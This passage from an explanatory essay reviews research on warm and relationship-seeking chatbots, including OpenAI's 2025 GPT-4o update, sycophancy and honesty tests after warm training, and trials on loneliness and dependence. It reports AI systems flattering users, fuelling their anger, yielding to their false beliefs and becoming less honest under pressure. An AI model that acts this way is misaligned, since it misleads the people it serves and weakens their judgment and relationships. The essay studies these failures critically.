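The models lost about as much accuracy on these tests from ordinary replies as from warm ones. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

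This is a serious challenge to the earlier result, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in that study stayed so accurate on the same conversations. Part of the reason may be that they were much larger, since small models seem easier to damage. A cold style may also improve accuracy by keeping answers direct. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones exaggerates the harm warmth does.

The newer study provides less evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, its three models gave the sycophantic answer on 94% to 96% of the questions in its sycophancy test, so warmth could make them almost no worse. The researchers also did not repeat the test in which a sad user states a false belief, where Ibrahim and colleagues had found the largest gap. When they added emotional sentences to questions from ten tests, the models became slightly less sycophantic, but their medical reasoning often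 suffered. The original Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering.

Some of the paper's results support the critics of warmth. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote training answers to prompts that resembled the tests, either warm throughout or with the tone suited to the task. The models lost much less accuracy overall. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models became less honest after warm training:

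| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The task-dependent answers were also firm when a user was seeking agreement, which may have helped as much as the reduced warmth did. Either way, developers have good reason not to make an assistant warm in every reply. GPT-4o mini got its best TriviaQA score with a prompt that limited warmth to emotional messages, while a prompt for warmth in every reply lowered the model's score from 73% to 62%.

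Developers may also be able to make a model warmer without making it more likely to give in to users. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a 2026 experiment in which training made four models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. It suggests that ordinary warmth training weakens safety because the direction for warmth in a model's activations partly coincides with the direction for complying with harmful requests. Training that increased warmth would then also increase harmful compliance, unless it also separated the two directions.

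### Tuning for approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem arose.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

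OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had approved. It has since said that it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that even good qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

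The episode shows how users' approval can mislead a company, though OpenAI's account does not measure harm to users. Experiments have come closer to measuring it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on research in which models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the point of view of someone asking for advice. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they still preferred it to a franker one.

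The preprint of that research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests a reason for the effect on apologies. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Economides and colleagues had imagined much the same situation in their example of a user who assumes malice. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that judged the two chatbots by trust, satisfaction or return visits would therefore have wrongly picked the sycophantic one.

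### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

These experiments mostly covered short encounters, but attachment takes longer to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used activation steering to set how strongly the model sought a relationship, with five settings from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. At the high end it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user, while at the low end it was formal and distant.

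Each participant was randomly assigned to one setting, to personal or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

| Outcome | Difference with the relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
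| How helpful it was (0–100) | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

People gradually came to like the relationship-seeking model less and the distant one more. But their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that one extra person will show it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations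 are also personal.

The researchers call this pattern "dependency", which sounds worse than what they measured. They used the term when one set of ratings rose while another fell, which will happen to some people by chance. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and mild sadness about that is not an illness. The study also compared two altered models, so it does not show what would happen if a company made an ordinary assistant slightly warmer.

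The health results are more solid. Participants felt better immediately after talking to the relationship-seeking model, but a month of these conversations made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small average effects in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), apparently because emotional health improved after political conversations and didn't change after personal ones.

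The trial also gives some support to Suleyman's concern. After a month, users of the relationship-seeking model scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still did not believe it, and a shift this small does not show that users would campaign for AI citizenship.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of +0.5. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model equivalent to a setting of +0.28. A developer who kept adjusting an assistant to suit users' immediate preferences might therefore unintentionally arrive at about the level that produces the most attachment.

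### Loneliness and heavy use

Many people already use chatbots for company. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the question extends beyond services that offer chatbots as friends or partners. Kirk and colleagues also note that families have sued companies after the deaths of young users. The average results of a carefully monitored trial are weak evidence about such cases.

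In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

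This trial does not establish that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT. Someone whose friends moved away during the month might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The researchers did randomise whether people used voice or text. The first version of the paper reported that voice users were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

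*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who still did had lower wellbeing. The researchers attribute the link mainly to less time spent with other people in person.

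The link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing through less time with other people is weak. A rise of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and a rise of one standard deviation in that time with 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. The researchers measured later use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. More than 60% of the original participants did not answer the second survey. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 people over 12 months to examine a similar theory, that easy but shallow conversations with AI may crowd out better ones with people. Their results suggest that lonely people who turn to chatbots may end up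 lonelier, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 296 first-year students texted another student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a better mood after chatting than after writing.

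Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's kindness. The lead author thinks giving support may matter as much as receiving it. This fits the objection that a chatbot gives up nothing by listening, since a listener who needs nothing also gives the user no chance to help. However, the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

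### The defenders' reply

Some experiments have found that companion chatbots benefit users. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. According to the review, it helped more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The researchers also observed the relief over a week, and feeling heard seemed to account for much of it. In another study the review describes, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without it.

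These results conflict less than they seem to. People often feel better after talking to a supportive chatbot, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial and the UBC experiment, but it is unclear whether this relief leads to lasting improvement. Short-term relief can still be worth having, even if it doesn't cure loneliness. The wellness companion may have had a lasting effect because its developers designed it to improve wellbeing, although students might also have reported feeling better because they knew they were getting help.

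The trials with the most discouraging results recruited people who had other options for company. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of adults, and the UBC study recruited first-year students, who have hundreds of potential friends nearby. Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, says AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. A chatbot displaces much less human contact for someone who would otherwise talk to nobody that day.

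Defenders of warmth can reasonably respond that the evidence on accuracy is against a warm tone in every reply, and that developers can train or instruct a model to be gentle with a grieving user and direct about a dose of medicine. But the model must then recognise which tone a message needs, and many messages need both. No study has yet shown that an assistant can stay accurate with users who are upset and mistaken while comforting them as well as a uniformly warm assistant does.

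Defenders also argue that psychological testing can reveal harm that ordinary tests miss. Kirk and colleagues' trial, a good example, used standard questionnaires on loneliness, anxiety and depression, and drew on a theory from addiction research to measure wanting separately from liking. But the questionnaires were given to the users, not the model. A test of sycophantic behaviour might have stopped OpenAI's update, but a personality test of the model probably would not have, because a model's account of its own agreeableness poorly predicts whether it gives in to users.

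### Telling service from attachment

Time spent, satisfaction and return visits can all rise whether an assistant helps its users or just keeps them using it. Other measures should differ between the two cases.

| Measure | If the assistant helps | If it mainly holds attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the user is upset and mistaken | As high as with a neutral user | Lower |
| Willingness to repair a quarrel after asking for advice | Unchanged or higher, where the user was at fault | Lower |
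| Liking and wanting over several weeks | Move together | Wanting rises while liking falls |
| Wellbeing after a month, against a group without the assistant | Higher | The same or lower |
| Time with other people | Unchanged or higher | Lower |

No single measure is enough to show whether warmth and engagement serve the user. A person recovering from an illness may see fewer people for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and a frank assistant might be accurate without comforting anyone. A comparison group matters most, because without one a company can't tell whether its assistant makes people lonely or lonely people choose to use it.

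The measurements also have to continue for long enough to show how the effects change. Companies often compare two versions of an assistant by giving each to a small group of users for a short time. If Kirk and colleagues had stopped after the first session, they would have found an 11-point engagement advantage for the relationship-seeking model, almost three times what remained by the twentieth session, and would have missed the growing sadness.
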